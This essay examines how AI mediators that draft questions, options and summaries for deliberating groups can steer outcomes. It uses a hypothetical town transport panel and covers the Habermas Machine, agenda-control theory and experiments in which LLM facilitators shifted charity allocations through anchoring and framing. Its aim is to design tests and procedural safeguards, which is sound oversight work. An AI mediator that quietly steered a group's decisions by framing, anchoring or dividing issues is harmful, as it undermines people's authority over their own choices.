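# Procedural safeguards on AI mediators' control of agendas and framing

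## What an AI mediator does and where it has discretion

An AI mediator is an AI system that poses questions, drafts options or statements, or summarises views for a group that is deliberating (discussing an issue to reach a shared position or decision). Current designs rely on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large bodies of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. The group may be a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents advise on public policy, or it may be a school board or a neighbourhood association. Human facilitators do similar work, but much of the interest in AI mediators arises because people would struggle to combine a thousand written opinions into one page.

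A mediator affects what the group votes on, even though it has no vote. The agenda is the set of issues and options a group considers, and the order in which it considers them. An option is a course of action the group could adopt. A frame is the wording and emphasis that present an issue as more about one consideration than another.

In a hypothetical example, a town asks a panel of 60 residents, seated at six tables of ten, to decide its transport budget for the coming year. The council supplies an AI mediator, which writes the questions, drafts spending options from the residents' comments and merges the six tables' views into one recommendation. The mediator could open with "How can the town cut traffic jams?" or with "How can the town help people who have no car?" A resident who answers the traffic question will probably think about junctions and journey times, while the other question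 brings to mind evening buses and safe pavements. The two questions frame the same budget differently, and the options the mediator drafts from the answers will differ too.

A mediator has discretion over a choice when it can make that choice without anyone else approving or checking it. It has no discretion over its questions if a council officer reads and approves every one. It has a good deal of discretion if it sorts 60 comments under five headings and nobody compares the headings with the comments. The people who build and configure the system also make choices, such as which voting rule it applies. They can write these down before the first session, but the mediator's own choices depend on each set of comments, so nobody can list them in advance.

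### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. The team, based mainly at Google DeepMind, ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five that spent about an hour on three questions. Group members wrote privately to the system and never spoke to each other, an arrangement known as caucus mediation. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, but they could earn a bonus.

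Someone decides what to ask before participants write anything. The researchers gave an LLM a few sample questions, had it generate more, and vetted the results, leaving about 5,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, the team picked nine questions on topics that earlier participants had rated as important. The people who answered had no say in the wording. On the transport panel, a resident who thinks the money should go to buses would have little option but to answer no to "Should the town build more cycle lanes?"

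Participants had five minutes to write their opinion in 10 to 200 words. A generative model, an LLM further trained for this task, then drafted many candidate "group statements" meant to express common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example of the number. The model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. Its builders stopped it from suggesting the same candidate twice but included no mechanism to make the pool diverse or representative. A view can therefore drop out before any voting if no candidate expresses it.

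The pool can also contain ideas that nobody in the group put forward. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had suggested this. It may well have been a good compromise, and the group voted for it, but the mediator put it on the agenda.

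Thirty-two statements are too many for people to read and rank several times an hour, so a second LLM, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank them. It takes in the question, one person's written opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score. The builders trained it on earlier participants' rankings using a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted chance that a person prefers statement 1 to statement 2 is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the statements' scores. A statement that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred to it. Sorting the statements by score gives the person's predicted ranking, which the system uses in place of an actual vote.

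Errors at this step may affect some groups more than others. Tessler and colleagues point out that LLMs may predict preferences less accurately for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. The 2,110 people whose data trained the system also included too few people over 65. This might matter in a transport panel, since older residents may have different views about buses than younger residents.

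The **aggregation rule** turns five predicted rankings into one winner. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and works out the winner from the sizes of the majorities. According to the explainer, the builders chose it because it prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote and resists strategic voting. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used rules ranging from weighing everyone's approval equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person's. The same predictions can produce different winners under different rules, so whoever picks the rule takes a position on how much a strong objection should count.

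After this simulated election, the participants themselves rate and rank a shortlist, normally of four statements, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. They can vote only for statements that reached the shortlist.

Each participant then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The generative model receives the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and drafts a new set of candidates. These go through the same prediction, aggregation and ranking. The model determines how much of each critique gets into the new text, and therefore how far the revision moves towards a dissenting minority. Finally, participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. In three large cohorts, they preferred the revision in 64% to 68% of cases.

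In the experiments, the process ended after one round of critiques. The system could run more, but the designers fixed the number beforehand. A participant who objects to something new in the revised text can vote against it but cannot submit another critique.

The machine's purpose is also a choice, and it underlies all the others. Its builders trained it to maximise the group's endorsement of a statement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design puts too much weight on agreement and reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions. Tessler and colleagues take a broader view of common ground, which can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. That answers part of the objection, since a mediator need not hide a disagreement. It doesn't settle who decides whether a given group should seek agreement at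 all. A budget panel, for example, might get more use from a clear account of what each side would have to give up.

The transport panel has six tables, so it would also need a further stage to combine their statements. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of tables, then among the clusters. Six tables would need a single merger, which would use the table statements in place of personal opinions. All the choices just described would arise again in that merger. Suppose two people at every table want the budget to pay for school crossings. They make up 12 of the 60 residents, but if each table's statement leaves out their request, the mediator has nothing about crossings to merge.

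### Why control of the agenda matters

This discretion can give the mediator a lot of power even when the residents have the last vote, as a small example from voting theory shows. Suppose the town can afford only one of more frequent buses (X), new cycle lanes (Y) and road repairs (Z). Three voters rank them as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Z | Y |
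| B | Z | Y | X |
| C | Y | X | Z |

B and C prefer Y to X, so Y beats X by two votes to one. A and B prefer Z to Y, so Z beats Y. A and C prefer X to Z, so X beats Z. Each option loses to one of the others, a pattern called a majority cycle, so "what the majority wants" has no single answer here even though every voter's ranking is consistent. The same thing happens on the panel if 20 residents share each ranking, with majorities of 40 to 20.

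The group now votes on two options at a time, and the winner faces the third. If the group starts with X and Y, Y wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, Z wins and then loses to X. If it starts with X and Z, X wins and then loses to Y. The option that enters in the last vote wins each time, so a mediator that sets the order picks the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

The order of votes still decides the outcome when voters look ahead. If Z is held back until the second vote, far-sighted voters see that Y would lose to Z, while X would beat Z. The first vote, between X and Y, is therefore a choice between X and Z as final outcomes, and a majority prefers X. X now wins instead of Z, but by the same reasoning the other two orders give Y and Z.

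A rule that uses all the rankings at once, such as the Schulze method, makes the order of voting irrelevant, but it cannot find a majority winner where none exists. If the three majorities are exactly equal, the result is a tie, and a tie-break that somebody wrote into the software chooses between buses, cycle lanes and road repairs. The rule also cannot select an option that was left out of the pool. If the mediator drafts only the bus and road repair options, buses win and nobody learns that cycle lanes would have beaten them.

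Real groups have far more than three options, which generally gives the agenda setter more scope. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when voters judge options on two or more dimensions, such as cost and coverage, and vote for what they prefer at each stage, whoever controls the agenda can almost always find a series of majority votes that leads to any outcome they want. The theorem does not establish how likely such outcomes are. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that it is much easier to lead the process towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

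Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe how they had a chance to shape the agenda when their large flying club met to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. The club chose the fleet that the agenda was designed to produce. In later laboratory experiments, groups with the same preferences, which the researchers induced with cash payments, made different choices when only the agenda changed. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, thought the laboratory result decisive but accepted that nobody can ever establish whether the agenda determined the club's choice.

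The flying club followed an agenda drawn up beforehand, but an AI mediator can write its next proposal after seeing the votes and critiques on the last one. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this flexibility adds to an agenda setter's power. With enough rounds before a fixed deadline, the setter in the paper's model gets her favourite outcome even when voters anticipate every later move, provided that for any other outcome there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Many problems about dividing money meet this condition. The proof assumes that the setter has a favourite outcome. A mediator trained to maximise approval need not have one, but the council that writes its instructions might.

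An agenda setter can also change the standards by which people judge the options. The political scientist William Riker used the word heresthetic for the art of winning by structuring the situation in which people choose, as opposed to rhetoric, which wins by persuading them. One such move is to introduce a new dimension, since a majority that agrees when judging by one standard may break up when it must also judge by another. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1984), Riker's main case is the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which at first voted by eight states to two for a president elected by the national legislature. After losing a vote on popular election by nine states to one, opponents turned the debate to the president's term of office, and in particular to the risk that a president seeking a second term would intrigue with the legislators who could grant it.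 Some delegates who had accepted legislative election objected to that risk. By September the states had rejected the original plan by eight to two. Riker suspected that one delegate, Gouverneur Morris, had planned the key sequence of motions, but admitted that there was no way to verify this.

A mediator could do something similar with a single prompt. Suppose 40 of the 60 residents favour road repairs when they compare costs, and the mediator then asks which option would do most for children who walk to school. Some of the 40 may switch to another option. The question is reasonable, and a resident may have raised it in a comment, but nobody could tell from the question alone whether it came from a neighbour or from the software.

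The organisers of such a panel, or anyone who later has to judge whether it was fair, will need to look at these decision points:

- how to find out whether the mediator is shifting the group's decisions
- how much of the agenda to hand to the mediator
- which mediator to use, and whether participants can refuse it
- which questions go on the issue list, the written list of what the group will take up
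- the order and wording in which each table meets the issues and options
- whether the group relies on one mediator or hears from several
- who checks the drafted options and statements before the group votes on them
- what happens to views that the winning statement leaves out
- which prompts, settings and outputs the organisers keep and publish
- which of these to pay for when the budget will not cover them all

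## Testing whether a mediator steers the outcome

A mediator steers a group when it changes what the group decides, whether or not anyone intends it to. Watching one deliberation cannot reveal this. If the transport panel gives buses 45% of the money, nobody knows what the same 60 residents would have given them without the mediator. Researchers therefore take many groups discussing the same question, randomly assign the mediator to some of them, and compare their decisions with those of the other groups.

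Measuring agreement, which many mediators aim for, can miss steering completely, so a test for steering also has to compare the average share that each option receives. Suppose tables without the mediator typically settle on 50% for buses, 30% for road repairs and 20% for cycle lanes, while tables with it settle on 40%, 30% and 30%. If everyone at each table accepts the result, agreement is perfect in both cases, even though a tenth of the budget has moved from buses to cycle lanes.

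Some designs make it hard to leave the mediator out. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to each other, so they would have had no group statement without some kind of mediator. In such cases, organisers can compare two mediators. If the shares differ, at least one mediator is affecting the outcome, but the comparison will miss the bias if both favour buses equally.

### An experiment with real donations

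Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran this kind of comparison with money at stake in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Working in groups of three over text chat, 879 participants (a few took part twice) divided $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, the members privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Participants knew that groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

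Study 1, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, using the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. Study 2, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two prompts against having no mediator. Under one prompt, the model had to summarise people's views and was not allowed to suggest allocations or ideas of its own. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, listed six ways a discussion can go wrong, such as agreeing too early or letting one person dominate, and the model was to step in only when it detected one of them. Every group went through all three conditions in random order.

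| Study 2 measure | No mediator | Summarising mediator | Principles-based mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement during discussion (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no mediator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
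| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in messages within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither mediator changed agreement significantly, but agreement had little room to rise because the median group without a mediator already finished on the maximum score of 100. Parisi and colleagues do report, however, that groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based mediator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one (p < 0.001 for both). In a transport budget, a 5.5-point shift would move £55,000 of every £1 million.

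Groups with Gemini in Study 1 gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a mediator. This is weaker evidence because Study 1 had no groups without a mediator, so the baseline must have come from people recruited separately.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the mediators turned unusual proposals into anchors, which are numbers that people adjust from when they make their own estimates. One participant mentions an extreme split, the mediator repeats it in a tidy summary, and it starts to look like one of the main options. In one Study 1 discussion, a participant proposed 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Another had chosen 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, but was happy to change. Gemini repeated both splits. The first participant then offered to go up to 50% too, Gemini asked whether everyone was comfortable with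 giving the orphans nothing, and all three accepted. They might have agreed on this split anyway, since all three preferred animals.

The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people without a mediator disagreed more. This fits the explanation, because a mediator would have more unusual proposals to repeat. But if repetition were the only cause, the summarising mediator should have produced the largest shift for the women's charity, and instead the principles-based mediator did. A direct test would let some mediators repeat participants' figures and forbid others from doing so.

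Mediators can also supply the anchor themselves. GPT-5 mini opened one discussion by offering three splits before anyone had proposed anything, and a participant replied "option b". A prompt can rule this out, as the summarising prompt did, but repetition is harder to rule out when the mediator's job is to repeat what people said.

### Why satisfaction ratings don't detect steering

Participants in Parisi and colleagues' Study 2 said they preferred the rounds with a mediator, and those who cared most about the result were the least likely to prefer having no mediator. Many praised the mediators for including everyone, in 90 comments favouring the summarising mediator and 106 favouring the principles-based one. The message counts don't support this praise, since participants wrote slightly less with a mediator present and the messages were spread about as unevenly among them as without one.

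The researchers also write that participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions that shifted the money, but their questionnaire had no question about trust. Participants' ratings straight after each round were almost identical with and without a mediator. It is safer to conclude that people liked having a mediator and that neither this preference nor their ratings showed any sign of the shift.

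Surveys from other experiments have the same weakness. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. This is reassuring about overt pressure, but a resident who reads a summary that puts cycle lanes first would probably not feel pressured either, even if the order influenced them. A council can learn whether residents would accept the mediator again by asking if they liked it, but it has to look at the budgets to find out whether the mediator influenced them.

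### Perceived objectivity

A mediator might also change decisions because people think a machine is impartial. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this in a letter to *Science* about the Habermas Machine, "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes". According to *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025), a summary by the research group MINT, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their argument that the model's parameters, like the voting rule, affect which statement wins. People who think a neutral calculation could only have produced the winning statement have less reason to object to it.

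Participants saw the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, worries in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that this would make them less inclined to examine the content. He calls for research on whether people judge the same statement differently when they think a machine wrote it.

The developers do not answer the letter directly in their later essay, though parts of it are relevant. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the machine's statements and how participants changed their beliefs. This addresses slanted wording but leaves open whether a perfectly balanced statement gets extra support because of who, or what, people believe wrote it. In the essay, the developers are more concerned about the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, in which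 people reject a computer's output even when it is better than a person's. To build trust, they recommend explaining how the system works and letting participants see and perhaps correct its predictions of their preferences. These measures would also help with undeserved trust.

There is also evidence of aversion to AI facilitation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this an "AI penalty". Aversion can coexist with overtrust, because sceptics may stay away while the people who take part trust the AI too much.

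Comparing groups with and without a mediator cannot separate the effect of the mediator's words from the effect of its reputation. Researchers could separate them by showing everyone the same statement and varying what they say about its author, but this means deceiving some of the participants. They could avoid the deception by instead telling half the groups how the system chose the statement, including which statement would have won under another voting rule. If support falls in those groups, part of the original support depended on people not knowing how the system chose the statement.

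### Other experiments on mediators and summaries

Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitator for comparison, so their results don't show whether a person would have moved the money just as much. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) included one. In that study, 281 groups of five chose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, which made the same second-best city look most attractive to everyone. The group could identify the best city only by pooling what its members knew. The best city won in 31% of groups with no help, 21% of those shown a one-off reminder to share information, 30% of those with a human facilitator (an untrained participant) and 23% of those with GPT-4o.

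These differences are not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out steering. With 70 groups in each of the two conditions, the results are compatible with GPT-4o having lowered the figure by as much as about 23 points or raised it by as much as about 7, relative to no help. GPT-4o did change the discussion. It often addressed people by name, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. A mediator can therefore broaden participation, though those in the charity experiment did not. Participants tended to say that next time they would choose whichever kind of facilitation they had just had, which is another reason to give preferences little weight.

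A similar experiment found a large change in decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, again with the facts divided among the members. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early favourites. It had no information about the candidates beyond what people typed. All three members picked the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% with it. The model also made unanimous votes more likely, and only unanimous groups could count as correct, so some of the gain may come from agreement rather than better judgement. Half of the mediated groups shared one mediator, and in the other half each member had a private one. Participants preferred the shared version, but each version led to the right choice in 26 of 46 groups.

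By the definition used here, GPT-5 steered those groups, mostly for the better. Organisers need to know about steering whether or not it does harm. In a hiring exercise with a correct answer, researchers can tell whether it did. In a dispute over buses and cycle lanes, which has no correct answer, a test can measure the shift but can't show whether it was harmful. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, by the developers of the benchmark DeliberationBench, points out that a model rewarded for leaving people's views alone might keep them from changing their minds when they want to. It proposes deliberative polling as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people receives information, discusses it in a structured way and answers the same questions before and after. By that standard, a shift towards buses would be less worrying if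 residents who had balanced briefings and no AI mediator moved the same way.

Summaries can change opinions outside group discussion too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary above their search results reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. Because the researchers chose the positions, the experiment shows the effect a slanted summary can have, but not how often a mediator that tries to be neutral will produce one.

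### How many groups a test needs

A single town cannot find steering of this size in its own results. For a comparison of two averages, the approximate number of groups needed on each side is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the shift to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the result varies from group to group. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there. Suppose the share for buses varies between tables with a standard deviation of 20 points. To detect a shift of 5.5 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 30.25, or about 207. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data brings this to about 210.

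The test therefore needs about 420 tables in total, or 70 panels the size of the town's. If the town gave the mediator to three of its six tables, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 46 points or more by the same formula, which underestimates this threshold for samples this small. Counting the 60 residents separately doesn't solve the problem, because people at the same table influence each other, so ten of them provide much less information than ten people who never met.

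The figure of 210 tables on each side depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the standard deviation to 10 points cuts it to about 52, and averages over ten people may well vary less than averages over three. Recording what each resident wants before the discussion and adjusting for it also lowers the number, by roughly half if the starting and final shares have a correlation of 0.7. Testing several options requires more tables, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. A standard correction for testing buses, cycle lanes and road repairs separately raises 210 to about 280.

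The same arithmetic applies to the charity result. Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement, and they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. In Study 2 they compared nine charities under two mediators, and about one of those 18 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Correcting for 18 comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.003 (0.05 / 18), so a result with p < 0.001 is still significant.

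The p-value is harder to assess because Parisi and colleagues do not state whether they tested group averages or treated the members as separate people. Each group met a given charity only once, under one of the three conditions, which leaves about 75 groups per condition. If they tested group averages, a 5.5-point difference reaches p < 0.001 only if those averages have a standard deviation of about 10 points or less. If they treated members as separate people, a standard deviation of up to about 18 would be enough, but the p-value would be too small because the test ignored the members' influence on each other.

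The largest difference found in an exploratory search also tends to be an overestimate, so a follow-up should plan for a smaller shift. Detecting a 3-point shift would take about 700 groups in each condition if the standard deviation were 20. The follow-up should also use longer discussions, because nobody knows whether an anchor from a five-minute chat would still affect the outcome after a weekend of argument.

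### What organisers can do instead

The council can ask for a test before the panel uses the mediator. The supplier recruits several hundred small groups online, gives them the town's actual questions, and reports the share for each option with and without the mediator. Parisi and colleagues paid $15 an hour for sessions that lasted about 53 minutes. At that rate, 420 groups of three would cost roughly $17,000 in participant payments, before recruitment fees and staff time. This is a lot for one town but reasonable for a supplier with many customers. The supplier should fix the options and the threshold for concern beforehand, so that it doesn't search the results for a reassuring comparison. It should also recruit everyone before assigning groups, and check whether more people drop out when they learn that they will have an AI mediator, because sceptics may leave those groups and distort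 the comparison.

The results apply only to the model, prompt and questions tested. A mediator that doesn't influence decisions about road repairs may still shift money away from buses, as the charity experiment suggests. Updating the model requires a new test. Paid strangers may also be swayed by a summary more easily than residents who will have to live with the bus timetable.

Organisers can also pool results from real deliberations. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) draws on three large events on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, where software moderates many small rooms at once. Each room typically has 5 to 12 people, and rooms that run together share the same agenda. A platform like this could turn on a mediator's summaries in a randomly chosen half of the rooms and, over time, build a larger sample than any town could afford alone.

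Pooling across towns is harder because their budgets contain different options, such as a tram line in one and a ferry in another. Towns could still pool results on a question that applies everywhere, such as whether the option the mediator names first gains support. They would all have to use the same version of the mediator and record shares in the same way. The first towns to take part would get their answer after they had spent the money.

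The transport panel's organisers can ask each resident for a private allocation before the mediator's first question and again after each summary. If support for buses drops by 15 points straight after a summary, they know to examine it. They could also re-run that step from the log to see whether the mediator would write the same summary again. Neither check can prove that the summary caused the drop, because the residents were also listening to each other.

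## How much agenda control a mediator needs for coherent results

The simplest protection against steering would be to give the mediator no control over the agenda. Any resident could propose any budget at any time, and the panel would vote on it against the current favourite. But if the residents' preferences form a majority cycle, the voting never settles, and whoever makes the last proposal before the session ends gets the control over the result that the organisers withheld from the mediator.

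The number of possible proposals is also a problem. If the town divides £1.5 million among buses, cycle lanes and road repairs in steps of £50,000, it has 496 possible budgets and 122,760 pairs of budgets to compare. If the panel instead sets an amount for cycle lanes, then one for buses, and leaves the rest for repairs, it has to agree on only two figures.

Having six tables adds a practical reason for some control. If one table decides how much to spend on evening buses while another debates parking charges, nobody can combine their answers. Someone has to keep all 60 residents on the same questions, and an AI mediator could probably do this more cheaply than six trained chairs.

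Too much control can undermine the freedom and equality that make outcomes legitimate. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, quotes the political theorist David van Mill's challenge to find rules of discussion that make outcomes stable without destroying that freedom and equality. For the panel, this means finding the least control that still produces a stable budget.

### Structure-induced equilibrium

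Legislatures often vote on complicated matters, and many of their decisions last. In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that these decisions last because procedural rules keep most proposals that would upset them from reaching a vote. He developed this explanation with Barry Weingast in 1981. The rules produce a structure-induced equilibrium, a stable outcome that majority preference alone would not give. Some alternative might still beat that outcome in a majority vote, but nobody is allowed to propose it.

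Shepsle concentrates on three features of legislatures. Members divide the work among committees, each committee may make proposals only on issues within its jurisdiction, and an amendment control rule limits how the whole body may change those proposals. A germaneness rule, for example, requires an amendment to concern the issue under discussion. Under this rule, a member who dislikes a proposal to spend £500,000 on cycle lanes may suggest a different sum but may not add a cut in bus fares.

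The panel could copy this by giving each table one part of the budget and letting the other five tables amend only that part. It could also keep everyone together and take the issues one at a time, which is simpler and has the same stabilising effect.

### A worked example with two issues

In the opening example, the town could afford only one of three projects. Suppose it can instead split £1.5 million among them. Voters A, B and C each have an ideal budget, shown here in units of £100,000.

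| Voter | Cycle lanes | Buses | Left for road repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Each voter prefers budgets closer to their own ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph with cycle lanes on one axis and buses on the other. On that graph, A's ideal is the point (2, 8).

The group votes on cycle lanes first. A, B and C want 2, 5 and 8 respectively. The median, or middle, figure of 5 wins because A and B prefer it to anything higher, and B and C prefer it to anything lower. On buses they want 8, 2 and 5, so the median of 5 wins again for the same reason, and the group ends up with X = (5, 5).

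If members may propose whole budgets, X is no longer safe from defeat. One alternative is Y = (6.5, 3.5), which moves £150,000 from buses to cycle lanes. Another is Z = (4.5, 3.5), which leaves £700,000 for road repairs instead of £500,000.

| Voter | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Distance to Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.24 | 6.36 | 5.15 | X, Z, Y |
| B | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.58 | Z, Y, X |
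| C | 3.00 | 2.12 | 3.81 | Y, X, Z |

Y beats X with the votes of B and C, Z beats Y with A and B, and X beats Z with A and C. The rankings and options match those in the opening example, where budget X gives the most to buses, Y gives the most to cycle lanes and Z leaves the most for road repairs.

When the group must vote on one issue at a time, nobody can propose Y against X, because Y changes two figures. Its supporters would need separate votes to raise the figure for cycle lanes to 6.5 and cut the figure for buses to 3.5. A and B would vote down the increase for cycle lanes, and A and C would vote down the cut to buses. Z fails in the same way. The rule therefore removes the voting cycle without changing anyone's preferences.

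Taking the median also gives voters little reason to exaggerate. A wants 2 for cycle lanes, but asking for 0 would not pull the median below 5. List notes that majority voting has this protection against exaggeration whenever people's preferences fit along a single line.

The example is simple because each voter wants the same sum for buses whatever the panel decides about cycle lanes. But some residents might want more buses only if the town doesn't build the cycle lanes. If the panel voted on buses first, those residents would have to guess the result of the vote on cycle lanes, so the order of the votes could affect the outcome.

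### Enforcing a rule and choosing one

A mediator needs little discretion to enforce the one-issue rule. It announces the issue, accepts any figure that a resident proposes, and rejects proposals about anything else. Even if it opens with a figure, such as 8 for cycle lanes, residents can amend it, and the vote still ends at 5 unless the opening figure anchors residents and changes what they want.

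Deciding how to divide the budget into issues is a much greater power. Suppose the mediator asks how much to spend on cycle lanes and buses together, and then how much more cycle lanes should get than buses. These questions are as reasonable as the original ones. The voters want totals of 10, 7 and 13, so the median is 10. They want differences of −6, 3 and 3 (A would give buses £600,000 more than cycle lanes), so the median is 3. A total of 10 and a difference of 3 give cycle lanes 6.5 and buses 3.5, which is Y. The voters and the voting rule are the same and the result is just as stable, but cycle lanes get £150,000 more and buses get £150,000 less.

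A mediator's control also depends on whether the group can amend its proposals. Under an open rule, anyone may propose a change before the final vote, while under a closed rule the group can only accept or reject the proposal. Suppose last year's budget gave 2 to cycle lanes, 1 to buses and 12 to repairs, and will continue if the group rejects the new one. All three voters prefer each of X, Y and Z to last year's budget, so a mediator with a closed rule can propose any of the three and win a unanimous vote. The council might well mistake that vote for a strong endorsement of the new budget, when it shows only that everyone preferred it to last year's.

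A completely open rule brings back the cycle. The one-issue rule lies between the two extremes because it allows any amendment on the current issue but none on other issues.

| Who controls what | Possible results in the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody restricts proposals | No stable result |
| The mediator enforces a fixed list of issues and accepts any amendment on the current one | X |
| The mediator decides how to divide the budget into issues | X, Y or others |
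| The mediator offers one budget for a yes-or-no vote | X, Y, Z or many others |

To produce a coherent result, the mediator needs only the power to enforce a list that someone else has fixed, and residents can write that list themselves.

Some amendments are still hard to rule on. If a resident proposes to pay for cycle lanes by cancelling a Sunday bus, an LLM could reasonably rule that the amendment is about cycle lanes or that it is about buses. Organisers can avoid many such cases by defining each issue as one sum of money. This won't work as well for questions that have no natural units, such as whether the town centre should feel quieter.

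### Riker's objection

Riker argued in 1980 that rules cannot solve the problem permanently, because groups also choose their rules. People who keep losing under a rule have a reason to change it. In the example, B and C prefer Y to X, so they would vote two to one to replace the separate questions about cycle lanes and buses with the questions about the total and the difference. If another procedure led to Z, the group could cycle among three procedures just as it cycled among three budgets.

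Appeals against the mediator's rulings create the same opening. Suppose the panel has 60 residents, 20 with each voter's preferences, and a simple majority can overrule the mediator on whether an amendment is germane. The 40 who prefer Y to X can then declare Y germane and adopt it. Requiring a two-thirds majority to overrule the mediator would not stop them, because they are exactly two-thirds of the panel, but requiring three-quarters would, because they would need 45 votes.

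The objection probably matters less for a panel that meets for a few weekends than for a legislature that sits for decades. Residents who agree on a procedure before they see any proposals cannot easily tell whom it will favour, and they may not have time to change it once they can.

Shepsle (2016) returns to Riker's concern in *The Rules of the Game* by contrasting two views of rules. Rules can be seen as fixed constraints within which people act, or as part of a wider equilibrium, in which a rule lasts only as long as people have reason to follow it. If the second view is right, the residents' acceptance protects the one-issue rule as much as the software does. A mediator that abandons the rule halfway through, even to let in a good idea, gives everyone who lost an earlier vote a reason to ask for an exception too.

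### The loss of package deals

Voting on one issue at a time also rules out bargains across issues, such as Y. Under Y, B accepts more spending on cycle lanes than he wants, C accepts less on buses, and both end up closer to their ideal budgets. But A ends up worse off, so blocking the deal is not obviously a loss overall.

Other bargains would benefit everyone. Suppose the 60 residents come from three neighbourhoods, 20 from each, and each neighbourhood wants a school crossing. A crossing costs every resident £10 and is worth £50 to each resident of the neighbourhood that gets it. In separate votes, each crossing loses by 40 to 20. All three together would cost each resident £30 and be worth £50 to them, so the package would win unanimously if anyone could propose it.

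The council could make an exception and let a package replace the issue-by-issue result at the end if at least 45 residents vote for it. The crossings would pass with 60 votes, while Y would fail with 40. A three-option cycle cannot occur under any threshold above two-thirds, because no resident with a consistent ranking can agree with all three majorities in the cycle. Cycles among more options can occur under higher thresholds, so the 45-vote rule gives only partial protection. The rule also lets 16 residents block a package that the other 44 want.

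### Whether discussion can do the work instead

So far the voters' preferences have stayed fixed, but discussion can change them. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that deliberation can create the conditions under which majority decisions are coherent. It helps if people agree on what they are disagreeing about, even if they never agree on the answer.

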